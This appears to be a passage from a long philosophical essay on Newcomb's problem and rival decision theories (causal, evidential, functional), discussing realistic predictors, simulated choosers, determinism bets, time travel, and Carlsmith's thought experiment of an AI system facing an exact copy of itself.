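One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. The causal theorist can answer from the table that two-boxers did better than one-boxers both among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones. One-boxers are still richer as a group, and Lewis said that "riches were reserved for the irrational". More of them had full boxes because of what the predictor found when it examined them. The predictor rewards a disposition, and it has already filled the box or left it empty by the time anyone chooses.

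The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing through a conversation between Rachel, who took both boxes, and Irene, who took one and won a million. Rachel asks Irene why she didn't take the extra thousand, and Irene asks in return why Rachel isn't rich. Joyce points out that this doesn't answer Rachel's question, because Rachel knows why she isn't rich and still wants to know why Irene left the thousand behind.

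Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that neither question could persuade the other side, because each assumes the asker's own standard of rational choice. Irene could even borrow Lewis's line and say that $1,001,000 is reserved for the irrational. They seem right, since both women accept every figure in the table but disagree about whether to compare the averages or the amounts within each column.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes imagining a theory enforced across a whole population, for example through education, and seeing how people fare. Causal theorists can accept that as a guide to education. If people go to school before the predictor examines them, teaching them to take one box makes the predictor more likely to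 fill their boxes, so a follower of CDT would support the lessons. But she could still think that a former pupil looking at the two boxes should take both.

### A predictor that someone could build

These arguments usually involve a predictor that nobody could build, and Neal suspects this is why people's intuitions about the problem are unreliable. In his August 2026 paper, he describes a predictor that would need only statistics, plenty of money and "flexible ethical principles".

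The predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts about them. Neal's example uses four attributes: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These give 16 categories. Groups of people differ in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box.

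Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent would take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent would. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice of a person's group, it correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger one. It then correctly predicts about 77 percent of each, far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

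The predictor can't learn how each group behaves by asking hypothetical questions, because people often act differently when the money is real. It first has to run fake games in which it claims a certain accuracy and perhaps bribes people to vouch for it. If the results show that it can't reach that accuracy, it tries again with a lower figure. Once the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve with the data, it can start playing honestly.

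The chooser must also have reason to believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her own case. Neal shows that she can have such a reason if she doesn't know her own category, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or genes. She has no such reason if she knows both her category and how the predictor treats people in it, as the philosophy student did. The biggest threat to this belief is private knowledge. She might think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes and doubt that anyone who knew only her height and birthplace could have predicted it. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70 percent of the time overall, but someone with a trait that only a fifth of people share should put its accuracy in her own case at 56 percent, which is still enough for EDT and CDT to conflict.

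The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to running such a game in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, though no such program existed, and 65 percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have used those answers to predict about 70 percent of the one-box choices and about 70 percent of the two-box choices. Neal notes that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested it on the same 40 people.

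### The same box for everyone

Neal argues that people who face his realistic predictor should take both boxes. He starts from a less disputed case. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, although smoking would be bad news about her health. Defenders of EDT can agree by using the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, Susan has already noticed whether she has the craving, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

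Neal then changes the story so that everybody has the craving and the lesion instead affects how people make decisions. Those who have it tend to reason like causal theorists, and so they smoke. Susan can no longer learn from her craving whether she has the lesion, so her decision is real evidence about her health, and under EDT it seems she should not smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, for the same reason as before. He admits this is an intuitive judgement, and a committed follower of EDT may not share it.

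His "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem is more persuasive. The predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population would do. If most would take one box, it puts a million dollars in every participant's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. A participant knows that 80 percent of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. She starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do so becomes

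(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By EDT's formula, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply in this version, because every participant gets the same opaque box and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. A one-boxer who expects to be rich is right only if most people choose as she does.

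A referendum has nearly the same structure if people vote only for selfish reasons and one vote has almost no chance of deciding the result. Someone might vote because her decision suggests that others who share her politics will vote too. Neal's counterexample is a conscientious liberal in a country where most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision is evidence only of how many conscientious people will vote. According to EDT, she should stay at home, because voting would be a sign of high conservative turnout. This is a strange reason to stay at home, though doing so might be sensible if voting is a nuisance.

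In the standard problem the predictor makes a separate forecast for each person, and it is harder to see what links the forecast to the choice. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if the chooser knew exactly how any of these was connected with her choice, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since that is true of every possible connection, it remains true when she doesn't know which one is real.

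John Pollock imagined that a single gene explains the predictor's success and that the chooser can take a test for it. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without being tested. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this last step. He argues that the test changes the problem, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only before she is tested.

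Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that someone who follows EDT should refuse the test even if it is free. A causal theorist would see no harm in taking it. Suppose half the population has each variant of the gene and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. By EDT's formula, taking one box untested is worth $900,000. Someone who took the test and then took both boxes would get $1,001,000 or $1,000 with equal probability, which is worth $501,000.

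### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal treats a predictor that is right 99.99 percent of the time differently, because he thinks it would have to predict even people whose choices depend on small accidents. A person's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He argues that the predictor could get such people right only by simulating their thoughts and surroundings in detail. Current technology is far from able to do this, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but a good enough copy may be possible.

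Neal assumes functionalism, roughly the view that anything that works like a mind is one. The simulated chooser is then conscious, and neither she nor the real chooser can tell from her experience whether she is a simulation. Neal also assumes that both care how much money the real one gets.

| The chooser is | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| the real person | The real person loses $1,000 |
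| the simulation | The real person gains $1,000,000 |

If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the calculation for CDT is

U(one box) − U(both) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So a follower of CDT takes one box, regardless of the predictor's accuracy or what the other version of her does. Taking one box is better as long as the probability that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. EDT also recommends taking one box, but with a difference of $999,000 times the accuracy, because its formula also counts her choice as evidence about the other version's choice.

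Every cause in this explanation comes before its effect. If Neal's chooser is the simulation, she chooses first, and her choice leads the predictor to fill the box. If she is the real person, her choice costs her $1,000 and doesn't affect the box. She takes one box because she doesn't know which one she is. Andy, by contrast, follows TDT and considers setting a result that he and his copy share. Neal's chooser considers only her own act, and the causal theorist can still hold that every act happens at a particular time.

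Neal adds an example to show that the real and simulated choosers need not make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, and every version takes one box with the same probability. The best probability is about 0.9998, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08. The eight cents come from the small chance that the real person takes both boxes while at least two of the simulations take one. Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the choosers should count as one person who must make a single choice. A defender of TDT could reply that all the versions still compute the same probability.

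The case for taking one box relies heavily on Neal's assumptions. He would have the chooser take both boxes if simulations aren't conscious, since she would then know that she is real, or if a simulated chooser wouldn't care what happened to the real one. He finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has almost exactly the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that she isn't that person. But many people care about their own future in a way they wouldn't care about a duplicate's.

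The claim that near-perfect prediction needs a conscious simulation is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky argued that a predictor could leave out whatever makes no difference to the decision, as Gauss left out most of the additions. If he is right, someone might face a nearly perfect predictor and know that she isn't a simulation. A predictor could already forecast the choices of philosophers who have published their answers to Newcomb's problem, but those philosophers could work out the forecast in advance, so they wouldn't be facing a real Newcomb problem. The hard case for Neal is someone who can't guess the forecast, even though the predictor has used a shortcut that makes it almost certain to be right. His arguments imply that she should take both boxes, and if she does, she will almost always leave with $1,000.

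### Whether the decision comes before the forecast

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011, without relying on simulations, that causal theorists should take one box. As Neal describes Spohn's view, the chooser has already made her decision when the predictor examines her, even if she has never heard of the problem. Thinking about it later only reveals a view she held all along. If so, her decision comes early enough to help cause the forecast, and the million dollars can be one of the decision's effects.

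Neal objects that people reconsider their views and sometimes end up with very different ones. Someone might intend to take one box, then think of the friend behind the boxes and change her mind. Spohn could answer that her latent view included being open to that argument. But then her "decision" at eleven is just whatever state of mind will lead to her act at noon, and it is hard to see when she *made* it. At noon she can't change what her state of mind was at eleven. Kant moved the will out of time because he thought nobody could be free if her choice depended on a past no longer in her power. Spohn keeps the decision in time, so by noon it is part of such a past.

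### Choices that change the odds

Dominance makes Newcomb's problem unusually easy for CDT. A 1978 example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Fusco retells, is harder. A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago, that almost certainly names the city she will go to. She values surviving at 10 and dying at 0, and starts out 60 percent confident that the book names Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 6 and going to Damascus 4. But as she sets off for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus begins to look better. If she turns toward Damascus, CDT gives her a reason to go to Aleppo instead.

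Ahmed uses a similar effect against the dominance argument. In his "Newcomb insurance" problem, the opaque box contains $100 if the forecast was "one box" and nothing otherwise, and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

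| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

With a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75, or $5, and betting "wrong" is worth −$5. So a follower of CDT bets "right" whichever box or boxes she has taken. Yet each plan that ends with this bet is $50 worse than another plan, whatever the forecast was. A critic can tell her, as two-boxers tell one-boxers, that she could have done better. Ahmed concludes that this complaint can't be a reason to prefer CDT, since it applies to followers of both theories.

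Neal points out that someone using CDT to choose a whole plan would go back and forth like the traveller in the desert. He concludes that no realistic predictor could run this game. He thinks that if the predictor used simulations instead, CDT would lead to a sensible choice once the chooser had dealt with the instability. This fits his demand for concrete cases, but Ahmed's point was about the logic of the complaint and may not need a game that anyone could run. A causal theorist could instead reply that dominance applies to the acts open to her at one time. When she takes the boxes she can't also place the bet, because she will still be free to bet either way.

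### Betting on the laws of nature

Ahmed also devised a challenge about determinism, which Adam Elga turned into a formal proof. As Fusco presents it, a woman is very confident of a deterministic theory of physics, D. She faces two bets, and in each she can raise her hand or keep it down.

In the first case, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it. The second case is a Newcomb problem. Let H be a complete description of the distant past that, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Since she can't affect the past, a causal decision theorist would keep her hand down.

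Elga proved that no single set of credences can justify both choices for all sizes of prize. He assumes that she gives no credence to logically impossible combinations, even when she is only supposing that she does something. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. If D stays 90 percent probable on either supposition, then H is at least 90 percent probable on the first and at most 10 percent on the second. By her own figures, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 in the second bet and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she should raise it.

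If she refuses to let the probability of H vary with her act, as CDT seems to require, she has no reason to make the first bet in favour of D. Raising her hand wins only if H is true, whereas keeping it down wins whenever H is true and perhaps at other times, so she would be willing to bet against a theory she firmly believes. Kant's interpreters faced a similar choice when they asked what would have been different if the liar had told the truth. Walker answered that the past would have been different, and Vilhauer that the laws would have been.

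Fusco defends CDT by denying that the woman must use the same credences in both bets. Learning the prizes can change how likely she thinks she is to take each option, which can in turn change her other credences. Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. One predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that she would go. She is 75 percent confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken.

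A second predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so a follower of CDT takes the bus. As she does so, she becomes surer that the predictor foresaw it. She would thus stay at home in one problem and leave in the other, although she starts with the same credences in both. According to Fusco, Elga has shown only that her final credences must differ between the two problems, and to make his case against CDT he would have to show that her initial credences must differ too.

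Someone might object that she could face both predictors at once. Fusco replies that this would be a third problem with its own prizes. Staying would pay $30 if both had foreseen it and nothing if neither had, while going would pay $25 or $20. Neither option dominates the other, so causal theorists are not already committed to a view about what she should do.

On Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent keeps shifting her credence towards whichever act currently looks better than average. This implies that the woman in Hoboken will stay at home in the first problem, so she would end up with $10 when she might have had $15. Fusco disagrees with Skyrms and prefers a version in which the agent can accept options that look worse for a while to reach a better final state.

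Fusco has found a real gap in the argument against CDT, but the New Jersey cases differ from the bets on D. Each town pays only if the predictor foresaw that she would go there, so either choice can look best, depending on her credences. In the first bet on D, keeping her hand down is at least as good as raising it whatever her credences are, provided that she holds the probability of H fixed and accepts Elga's assumption. Changing her credences therefore isn't enough to make raising it look better. She also has to reject the assumption and, when she considers keeping her hand down, give some credence to D and H both being true. But D and H together imply that she raises it, so she would be supposing something logically impossible, much as a follower of TDT does when he supposes that his computation returns a value it doesn't return. Causal theorists can't easily object to TDT on those grounds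 if they need such suppositions themselves.

### News from the future

Time travel might seem to let a causal theorist affect the past. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a story by the philosopher Nikk Effingham in which his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Time can't be changed, so the war looks certain. But someone could poison Effingham with polonium, use hypnosis or torture to convince him that a war has happened, and send him back. The visit would then happen exactly as it did, without any war. Effingham thinks it would be rational to do this.

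The plan would cause the visit and make the dying man's report false, but it wouldn't stop any missiles. If a war is coming for the usual political reasons, poisoning Effingham seems to make no difference to it, so a causal theorist might conclude that she would be torturing him for nothing. Effingham disagrees. He thinks that in cases of time travel even a causal theorist should act as EDT recommends, and can do so for causal reasons.

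Huw Price thinks that cases of supernatural foreknowledge show that CDT is mistaken in general and should give way to a view he calls "EviCausalism". He and Effingham both claim that what causally depends on an act is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. On that view, strong enough evidence linking the choice to the money might make it correct to say that the money depends on the choice.

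Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal theorist can consistently keep taking both boxes in these cases. She may look absurd for giving up a million dollars that she had every reason to expect from taking only one, but they argue that looking absurd is an aesthetic failing and doesn't make her irrational. One-boxers can look absurd too, since they leave behind $1,000 they could have picked up.

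Their reply shows that she can be consistent, but it doesn't settle what causal dependence is. If Price is right about that, she can't assume that the contents of the box are independent of her choice. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she has good reason to think they are, because if an outside force that the predictor hadn't foreseen had pushed her hand towards one box, the contents would have been the same. This test is harder to apply to Effingham's story. The polonium that someone gives him tomorrow is already part of what happened today, and nobody can say what today would have been like without it.

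## Whether the agent is an algorithm or one running of it

CDT's advice is hardest to accept when an agent faces an exact copy of itself. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone copies it perfectly, puts the copy far away, and gives both systems identical inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can "cooperate" by sending the other $1,000,000 or "defect" by taking $1,000 for itself. The names come from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

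| The agent receives | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor, so defecting dominates cooperating just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. No signal can reach the copy before it chooses. Two followers of CDT therefore both defect, and each gets $1,000.

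Carlsmith thinks defecting here is "totally crazy". Unless one of the computers malfunctions, the two systems will do the same thing, so the agent can't defect while its copy cooperates. He says that, for practical purposes, the agent controls what the copy does. It can make words appear on the copy's whiteboard by writing them on its own, and it couldn't make the two boards differ even if offered ten million dollars. He calls this "acausal control" because nothing passes between the two rooms.

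Two of the causal theorist's usual replies don't work in this example. She can't complain that a predictor has decided to reward irrational people, because there is no predictor. She also can't use Neal's solution, which requires a simulated chooser who cares how much the real one gets, because each of Carlsmith's systems cares only about its own money. Carlsmith points out that even a system with no idea which of the two it was would still defect under CDT.

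### Deciding on Friday what was true on Monday

Suppose the program was copied on Monday and both systems choose on Friday. The program's state on Monday and the rules it runs by already fixed what it would do. Opponents of free will conclude from such facts that nobody is free, since a free agent would have to be able to choose the past. Carlsmith thinks the agent *is* free to cooperate or defect, and concludes that in some sense it can choose the past. If someone saved a backup on Monday and ran it on the same inputs after the agent had chosen, the backup would make the same choice.

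He doesn't mean that Friday's choice alters Monday, in the way that someone might replace the milk in a fridge with juice. Like Yudkowsky, he separates determining a thing from changing it. (Walker also argued that a free choice in a deterministic world would bring the whole past with it, but he thought this was a reason to reject Kant's theory.)

The backup is weaker evidence of control over the past than it may seem. If the agent cooperates, then it was already true on Monday that the program *would* cooperate if run on these inputs. That is a fact about what a certain state leads to, and it didn't require anything to happen on Monday. In Newcomb's problem, something did happen earlier, because the predictor either put in the money or didn't. Carlsmith could add a past event to his own example by running the copy on Thursday, if neither system could tell which day it was. As it stands,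 the example mainly supports the claim that an agent can settle what a program returns.

### Good news and the smoking lesion

EDT recommends cooperating without appealing to control. Suppose the agent starts out 99 percent confident that its copy will defect. By CDT's formula, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that an agent who cooperates shouldn't expect $10,000, because its copy will cooperate too and send it a million. EDT values each act by what the agent should expect to receive given that act. On this evidential reading, the agent "controls" the copy only in the sense that its act is excellent evidence of what the copy does.

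Lewis would call this managing the news. Carlsmith answers that in a deterministic universe the news about the future is already fixed too, yet someone who hopes that history includes her eating a sandwich can go and make one. He adds that it is surprisingly hard to manage news about things one really can't influence. If a woman is 70 percent confident that her candidate lost yesterday's election, she should still be 70 percent confident after refusing to read the newspaper or writing a better headline on it.

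The smoking lesion seems to show that EDT can nevertheless go wrong in this way. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion have a 99 percent chance of a fatal cancer and everyone else has a 1 percent chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to Susan and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 80 percent of smokers have the lesion and only 20 percent of non-smokers do. The probability of escaping cancer is then 20.6 percent for smokers and 79.4 percent for non-smokers, so

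V(smoke) = 1,000 + 0.206 × 1,000,000 = 207,000

V(refrain) = 0.794 × 1,000,000 = 794,000

By EDT's formula she should give up smoking, although that wouldn't protect her from anything.

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke. In both problems, something the agent's act can't affect settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then chooses whether to take a small one. Yudkowsky found a difference between the problems. A follower of CDT would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would do nothing for her health.

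According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference is that the predictor models how the agent decides, while the lesion doesn't model anything. So when a follower of FDT imagines her decision function returning "smoke", she holds her risk of cancer fixed. She smokes, and in Newcomb's problem she takes one box, which is what most people who find both examples persuasive want. But this is an advantage over EDT only if EDT really recommends that Susan refrain from smoking.

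### Whether introspection removes the correlation

Defenders of EDT say that it usually doesn't. According to the tickle defence, Susan has noticed her craving, so she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) studies a more general version due to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells argued that the lesion, or whatever the predictor detects, can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further information. He called this knowledge of her own mind a "metatickle".

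If this works for the lesion, it should also work for the predictor, and EDT will recommend taking both boxes. But introspection would have to remove nearly all of the correlation. Let a be the probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and b the probability that it is there if she takes both. By EDT's formula,

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000(a − b) − 1,000

When a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $799,000 higher than that of two-boxing. It is lower only when a − b is less than 0.001.

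Skyrms modelled deliberators who keep shifting towards whichever act currently looks better, and he found an obstacle. He assumed that the difference between a and b shrinks to nothing as a deliberator approaches certainty about what she will do. If she starts undecided, one-boxing looks better and she moves towards it. When the difference has fallen to 0.001, the two acts look equally good and she stops. If she came any closer to certainty, two-boxing would look better and she would move back. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box but never loses what Skyrms called "those nagging Eellsian doubts".

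Huttegger thinks that she has stopped too soon. While any correlation remains, she may still have something to learn about how she decides. In his model, the difference between a and b keeps shrinking as she reflects, even when the two acts look equally good. Once it drops below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. The result holds for any smooth process in which she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act looks better and the correlation steadily disappears, provided nothing else affects her deliberation.

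Lewis had replied to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories. He accepts that the correlation can survive if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out for herself. But he says she then doesn't see herself as acting "with integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts.

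Exact copies are a harder case for this approach. Jeffrey thought that once a prisoner has a settled preference, he learns little more about the other prisoner's choice by acting. That may be true of Carlsmith's systems, but it doesn't make their acts independent. Suppose the agent has settled on cooperating and then considers defecting at the last moment. If some quirk of its program made it defect, even one it had overlooked, the same quirk would make the copy defect too. Only a hardware fault in one machine could make their choices differ.

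A follower of Eells might answer that an agent acting with integrity assigns zero probability to acting against its settled preference. EDT's formula then has no value for the rejected act, because it would have to condition on an event with zero probability. This is a problem for anyone who applies the formula at the very end of deliberation, but it is not an argument for defecting.

The tickle defence makes Carlsmith less confident that the smoking lesion refutes EDT. He doesn't think it covers every version, since a lesion might make someone value smoking without her knowing that she values it. He also says EDT would lose much of its appeal for him if defending it made it so much like CDT that it recommended defecting against an exact copy. EDT's defenders therefore have to explain why the correlation with the copy should affect the agent's choice when the correlation with the lesion should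 not. Soares does this by specifying what the two copies have in common and what that shared thing controls.

### Soares and Nesov on who is in control

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's "acausal control" seems magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" to mean a single machine. If two machines carry out the same computation on the same inputs, Soares thinks there is no further fact about which one is you, because both are. On his view, when you write on the whiteboard, you write in both rooms.

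Two agents would need to share a whole mind to write the same words on a whiteboard, but they can make the same choice in a simple game while sharing much less. Soares therefore distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is only a small part of her. He imagines a predictor who has no idea what she would draw but can easily tell that she will take one box. The predictor has worked through her algorithm without reproducing the whole person. Soares concludes that the algorithm controls what is in the box, and that he, the whole person who follows it, does not.

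He offers a comparison with calculators. Someone checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1,331, and bets according to the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1,331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes the same division. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. A person choosing at noon is like the longer calculation, because the predictor has used only part of what she does.

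Nothing in this account acts backwards in time. Each instance of the algorithm affects only what comes after it, but some instances come before others. The predictor's reasoning leads it to fill the box, and the person's reasoning leads her to take it. The algorithm can be said to control the past only because one of its instances is earlier than another. Soares thinks it controls nothing before its first instance. A causal theorist could accept all of these claims about what causes what.

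Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controlled the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controlled him, since he couldn't make it recommend two boxes however hard he tried. He allowed that people who are still torn between decision theories contribute more to the choice themselves. Carlsmith suspected that their disagreement might be largely about how to talk. That seems right about how much money is in the box, since they expect the same amount, but less clearly right about who acts.

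Vladimir Nesov, who has also worked on these theories, identifies the agent with the algorithm for a different reason. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he argues that an agent's policy can determine which of its instances exist, as well as what they do. For example, a grandfather might decide to have children only if his grandchildren would take one box. Nesov also imagines five rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. Identical copies of an agent write an integer on a blackboard, and a room is occupied only if its number is within one of that integer. If their algorithm returns 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, and if it returns 7, all five rooms are empty. Nesov infers that we should think of the agent as the algorithm, acting through its instances, and not as one instance that controls the others.

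In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov applies a similar idea to Newcomb's problem. He writes the problem as a short program that takes no inputs. One part makes the forecast and another makes the choice, and the two may look quite different as long as they return the same answer. The program's code determines how much money it returns. If the agent looked only for its own code, it would see that its choice affects which boxes it takes but miss that the forecast also varies with the choice. It has to work out where its decision makes a difference. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere," Nesov writes, and he calls this "ambient control".

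He recognizes that it may be hard to say which algorithm an agent is. An agent that reasons for too long can lose its influence over instances that don't reason as far. An instance can also switch from one algorithm to another, perhaps because of what the first one decided.

The five rooms show that an occupant shouldn't take her presence for granted when she compares integers. They give less support to the claim that the agent *is* the algorithm. If the algorithm returns 7, nobody is there to write it. At most, whoever arranged the rooms has worked out what an occupant would write. If returning a value counted as acting, the agent would have acted even though nobody did anything in any of the rooms.

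### Whether a function can decide anything

If an abstract agent really acted, it would act atemporally, so it would face the objections that Pike and Coburn raised against an eternal God. Yudkowsky, Soares and Nesov don't discuss those objections when they set out their theories, so any comparison is an inference from what the two sides say.

A function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a series of steps for finding the output. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, are different algorithms for the same function. FDT is defined in terms of functions, while Nesov writes about algorithms. Functions and algorithms are both abstract, whereas an instance is a physical process that happens on a particular machine at a particular time.

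An algorithm's steps have an order, which makes algorithms look better suited to deliberation than functions, but this order, like that of the whole numbers, is not an order in time. Time passes only when somebody or something carries out the steps. Craig's defence of a God who doesn't deliberate can't be extended to an algorithm that nobody runs, because it relies on God's already knowing the answer, and such an algorithm doesn't know anything.

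Coburn would ask when the copies' algorithm decided to cooperate, and we could only give the times at which the machines ran it. Even the less demanding notion of deciding that Lodzinski and Craig used for God requires that the choice could have been different. A function's output could not have been different, just as the product of 7 and 8 is 56 in every possible world, because a function that returned "defect" where this one returns "cooperate" would be a different function.

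Perhaps an agent can decide without being able to decide otherwise, as Kant thought God does. But Kant's God has a will that responds to reasons, while an algorithm only specifies what a response would be. Similarly, a recipe may include an instruction to take the bread out when the crust turns brown, but a baker has to notice that it has.

Much the same is true of intending. As Craig's sunbather shows, a desire doesn't have to be about the future, but it does have to belong to someone. The algorithm that Carlsmith's systems run ranks outcomes by how much money they bring, and perhaps a machine that runs it really wants money. But if the ranking alone were enough for a want, there would be a want for every possible ranking, including rankings for machines that nobody will ever build, which is very hard to believe.

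Carrying out a decision is the biggest difficulty for an abstract agent, as it was for God. Stump and Kretzmann could answer Pike by saying that God has direct causal relations to things in time, but nobody attributes such causal powers to a function. The copy's button goes down because of electrical events in the copy's computer.

The algorithm can still help to *explain* why both buttons go down, just as the product of 678 and 987 helps to explain why two working calculators agree. Mathematical facts often explain things without acting on anything. For example, a teacher can't arrange 23 pupils in two or more equal rows with more than one pupil each, because 23 is prime. Andy's causal diagram requires the abstract node to play only this explanatory role.

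If the agent is literally an algorithm, then, it does even less than an eternal God. God's defenders can describe a thin kind of deciding and intending, and the main dispute is about carrying out an intention. For an algorithm, all four activities happen only in its instances.

Soares's suggestion that "you" refers to every instance at once is easier to defend. Such an agent would be scattered across two rooms, or exist at both eleven and noon, but it would not be outside time. If a theatre company performs a play at two and again at seven, each performance happens at its own time and takes a couple of hours. A scattered agent would similarly deliberate twice, so its situation, though strange, wouldn't involve atemporal action.

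### Choosing as one instance among several

If the agent is a single instance, all four activities are easy to find. On Friday, Carlsmith's system compares its options for some time, decides to cooperate, intends to press the button and then presses it. All four have dates. The decision also settles the fact that this function returns "cooperate" for this input, and only that fact has no date.

Ordinary acts settle undated facts too. If Paul mows his lawn one afternoon in 1995, it is true at every time that he mows it that afternoon, although the mowing takes only an hour or two. But that truth obviously depends on Paul, whereas the function would have the same value if nobody had built either machine. In this respect the agent is more like a student who finds out what 678 × 987 is by working it out. Unlike the student's answer, though, the agent's result depends on which option the reasoning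 favours, and the agent is the one doing the reasoning. Whether the agent therefore *settles* the result depends on whether we can make sense of the function returning something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write as though the agent were an instance. In their version of the copy problem, a woman facing her psychological twin treats her decision process as one implementation of a function that the twin also implements, and asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* similarly describes FDT as advising each instance to act *as if* it were choosing for both. The essay adds that calling running code an "agent" is already an abstraction, because it leaves out the loops, function calls and arithmetic that make up the code. Someone can describe an instance abstractly in this way without taking it to be an abstract object.

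*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up FDT in a slogan: "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." A single instance can follow this advice at a particular time. The paper treats FDT as a form of CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a rule instead of a single act, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The first change alone wouldn't make the twins cooperate, because one twin's choice of a rule has no physical effect on the other's. The second change leads them to cooperate, but it would require something like a formal theory of logical causation.

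Treating the agent as an instance avoids the problems of atemporal action, but it makes FDT's advice harder to justify. If Soares is right that each instance affects only what comes after it, Andy can't affect the contents of the box at 8, as two-boxers say. If the agent is instead the algorithm, taking one box is clearly better, because the algorithm determines both the forecast and the choice. But the million dollars is useful to Andy, not to the algorithm, and he needs a reason to choose as if he were determining what every instance does.

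Carlsmith's copies provide the best reason so far. Each knows that it will get $1,000,000 if it reasons its way to cooperating and $1,000 if it reasons its way to defecting, and nobody has filled any boxes beforehand. A causal theorist can fairly say that each copy would still have got $1,000 more by defecting while the other cooperated, but she is asking the agent to regret missing an outcome it knew it couldn't get.

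### Whether any of this needs time to be unreal

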